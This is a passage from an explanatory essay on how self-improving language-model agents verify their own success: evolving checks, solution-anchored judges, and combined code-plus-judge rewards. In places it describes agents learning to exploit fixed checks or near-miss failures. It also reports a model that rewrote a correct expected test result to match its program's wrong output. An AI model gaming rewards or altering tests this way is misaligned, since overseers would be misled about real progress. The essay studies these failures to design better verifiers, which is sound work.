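The benchmarks' own graders scored the results. The share of tasks the agent passed on all three attempts rose from 45% to 54% on 50 office tasks, and from 78.4% to 83.7% on 104 tasks from Claw-Eval, a benchmark of work in simulated services. The average score rose by 1.2 points out of 100 on the office tasks and by 2.0 on Claw-Eval, but only the Claw-Eval gain was statistically clear.

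Most of the improvement seems to come from revising the work. Always submitting the revision, instead of choosing among three candidates, raised the share of tasks passed three times to 56.0% on one benchmark and 87.5% on the other. Choosing among candidates gave slightly higher average scores, but the difference was not statistically clear on either benchmark.

*Reward Engine* does not report results without the attack, the repairs or the freezing, so how much each contributes is unknown. The filtering experiment by Zhou and colleagues is better evidence that counterexamples matter. *Reward Engine* also does not compare methods at equal compute, and more attempts alone might produce some of the gain.

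### How a moving check can fake progress

Suppose an agent tidies the kitchen properly in 20% of its attempts. At first, its check passes 5% of failures and rejects 10% of successes, so it records a success rate of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%. The check is then revised, and it passes 30% of failures while still rejecting 10% of successes. The recorded rate rises to 42%, although the agent behaves as before.

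Such false progress would lead to more practice, as in the potato example. If the revision had made the check stricter, the agent would seem to be forgetting a skill it still had.

If the check is frozen, recorded success can rise only because the agent's attempts have changed. The change may not be an improvement, since the agent can learn to exploit a fixed check too. When a check has to change, the system can apply the new version to stored attempts from before and after the revision. In the example, both sets would score 42%, showing that the agent had made no progress.

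### Letting the check evolve with the agent

A frozen check can also become less useful as the agent improves. A check that distinguishes burnt breakfasts from edible ones gives no guidance once every breakfast is edible. *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the check while the agent works through a sequence of tasks. People supply the tasks, such as writing a story or answering a difficult question, and the models' weights stay fixed.

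The check is a program that combines a language model's scores on several criteria. To test it, Xu and colleagues take a response and make a copy with one fault, such as a missing requirement, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. The check should score the original higher. Each pair isolates one fault, unlike the failure cases for the water bottle.

The system scores each check on each kind of fault and selects the check whose lowest score is highest. The score is 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs of that kind that the check gets right. A check that gets 95%, 95% and 50% right on three kinds has a higher average than one that gets 75% on all three, but the system selects the second because the first does no better than chance on one kind.

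At intervals, a language model proposes new checks based on a summary of the completed tasks. A new check replaces the current one only if it does better on its weakest kind of fault, wins more held-out pairs than it loses against the current check, and does not get much worse on any kind of fault. Xu and colleagues test every new check on the same fixed pairs, which limits how far an update can lower the standard.

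Letting the check evolve had a small measured benefit. On a benchmark of difficult user requests, a separate judge preferred the system's responses to the model's unaided ones 58.3% of the time when the check evolved and 56.6% when it stayed fixed. Two updates to the checks for story writing had larger effects. The reported scores imply that, on their weakest kind of fault, the old checks got only 37.5% and 46% of pairs right, counting ties as wrong, while the new ones got every pair right. The new checks also chose better on separate pairs of responses. These results are stronger evidence for replacing a bad check than for updating a good one.

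Xu and colleagues warn that an evolving check can reinforce its own errors, and recommend human oversight and a way to restore earlier versions. If the agent invents its own goals, pairs built at the start may also not represent the goals it sets later. Storing the version of the check with each mastered goal would help, because someone could then retest the goals that a faulty version had approved.

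### AgentEvolver: comparing attempts with a solution that ran

*AgentEvolver* (Zhai, Tao and colleagues, 2025) keeps a language-model judge but gives it a worked solution for comparison. The system writes its own tasks for two benchmarks, AppWorld (everyday apps) and BFCL (multi-step tool use). People supply a description of each environment and their preferences for task style and difficulty.

A language model first explores the environment without a task. Another call then turns the record of that exploration into a task and extracts the steps that solve it. The system reruns those steps and discards the task if they fail. When the agent later attempts the task, the judge checks whether it has taken all the essential steps or equivalent ones. The judge also gives a score of zero to any attempt with unjustified irrelevant or repeated steps, so it could reject a successful but roundabout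 attempt.

The judge can base its verdict on a sequence of actions that has worked in the environment, which LMA3's judge did not have. But running the steps shows only that they can be carried out, not that they do what the task asks. If the task is to delete old messages and the solution archives them instead, every step may still run without an error. Zhai and colleagues do not add failure cases that the judge must reject.

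The experiments suggest that the anchor matters a great deal. Training with a simple judge barely improved the agent. Detailed scoring rules helped significantly, and adding the worked solution made the agent perform nearly as well as one trained on human-made tasks.

A 14-billion-parameter model trained only on tasks it wrote itself improved from 18.0% to 44.3% on AppWorld and from 41.6% to 60.3% on BFCL, as scored by the benchmarks' own tests. Training on the benchmarks' original tasks gave 46.1% and 68.6%. But the judge was a much larger model than the agent, so the results don't show that an agent could judge itself this well.

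### Rewarding only when code and a judge agree

A designer can also combine a programmed check with a judge, as *Reward Engine* does when it chooses between outputs. Language-model judges must rank a candidate above an ordinary attempt, and the candidate must pass every test that the ordinary attempt passes.

Suppose an agent in a simulated kitchen sets itself the goal "serve a nicely laid breakfast for two". The simulator stores where the plates are and whether food is cooked, but not whether the meal is a breakfast or looks nice. Code can check the stored facts, and a judge given a picture of the table can assess the rest.

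```python
def food_served(kitchen):
    ready = [plate for plate in kitchen.plates
             if plate.place == "dining table"
             and any(food.cooked for food in plate.foods)]
    return len(ready) >= 2

def reward(start, end, picture):
    return (not food_served(start)
            and food_served(end)
            and judge(picture, "Is this a nicely laid breakfast?"))
```

Suppose the agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts. Another 95 attempts are near misses that satisfy the code, such as two plates of roasted carrots. The code rejects 4% of the successes. A judge used alone passes 9% of failures and rejects 9% of successes, as LMA3's did. The table assumes that the code and the judge reject successes independently of each other.

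| When the agent gets a reward | Real successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge says yes | 45.5 | 85.5 | 35% |
| The code passes | 48 | 95 | 34% |
| Either says yes | 49.8 | 172 | 22% |
| Both say yes, and the judge accepts 9% of near misses | 43.7 | 8.6 | 84% |
| Both say yes, and the judge accepts 50% of near misses | 43.7 | 47.5 | 48% |
| Both say yes, and the judge accepts 90% of near misses | 43.7 | 85.5 | 34% |

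If the judge accepts near misses no more often than other failures, requiring agreement removes nine-tenths of the false rewards that the judge alone would give. It only slightly raises the share of missed successes, from 9% to about 13%, and the average wait for a deserved reward, from 22 attempts to 23. Each added check increases both further, though, much as errors add up across the criteria of a rubric.

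But near misses are the failures a judge is most likely to accept. Two neat plates of carrots look much more like breakfast than an empty table does. A judge could accept half of the near misses and still pass only 9% of all failures, so its average error rate would not reveal the problem. If it accepted 90% of the near misses, agreement would be no more reliable than the judge alone.

Before training, the designer can show the judge near misses that pass the code and measure how many it accepts. If it accepts many, the designer can improve the question, add evidence or move another condition into code. The test is worth repeating during training, because the agent will learn to produce any failure that reliably passes both the code and the judge. Comparing their verdicts won't reveal such a failure, because both accept it.

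### When one model writes the task, the check and the counterexamples

The main objection to these designs is that one language model often writes the check, the example solution and the failure cases. If it misinterprets the goal, all three may contain the same mistake. For example, if the model wrongly treats a "continental breakfast" as a hot meal, it could write a check for hot food, a solution with fried eggs and a failure case with cold croissants. The check would pass every test, and the agent would learn the wrong goal.

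*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found this kind of error in assigned engineering problems, for which models wrote both programs and tests. In 71 of the failed cases (28.5%), the program and its reference calculations shared an untested assumption or an error. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a material property the same way in both. On another problem, it replaced a correct expected result with a calculation that matched its program's wrong output. The percentage covers only failures, so it doesn't measure how often models make such mistakes overall.

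One reply is that running the code reveals many errors, even if one model wrote all of it. A model may refer to an order that doesn't exist, for example, but a database query will reveal the mistake. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a single small model wrote the tasks, checks, solutions and failure cases, yet the filter removed most of the flawed tasks and the agent improved on independent tests. The objection applies mainly to errors in interpreting the goal, which running the code can't reveal.

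Separating the roles should help with some of those errors. *Reward Engine* hides the check from the models that label its test cases, and on Claw-Eval it also uses judges from several model families. If one model thinks a continental breakfast must be hot, another may label a breakfast of cold croissants a success and expose the error. Different language models often make the same mistakes, so this reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

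A designer can also know the correct verdict from how a test case was made. Xu and colleagues remove a required passage from a response, so the original should win, and no model has to decide which version is better. This works as long as the edit removes something the goal requires. For a self-set goal, the system could take a successful attempt and undo one part of it, such as by putting one of the two plates back in the cupboard.

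People still need to review some checks to catch misunderstood goals, but they don't have to inspect every one. If 5% of an agent's checks tested for the wrong thing, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. A reviewer who read only the code might miss the mistake, so the reviewer should read the goal first and write a few cases that should pass or fail before looking at the model's cases.
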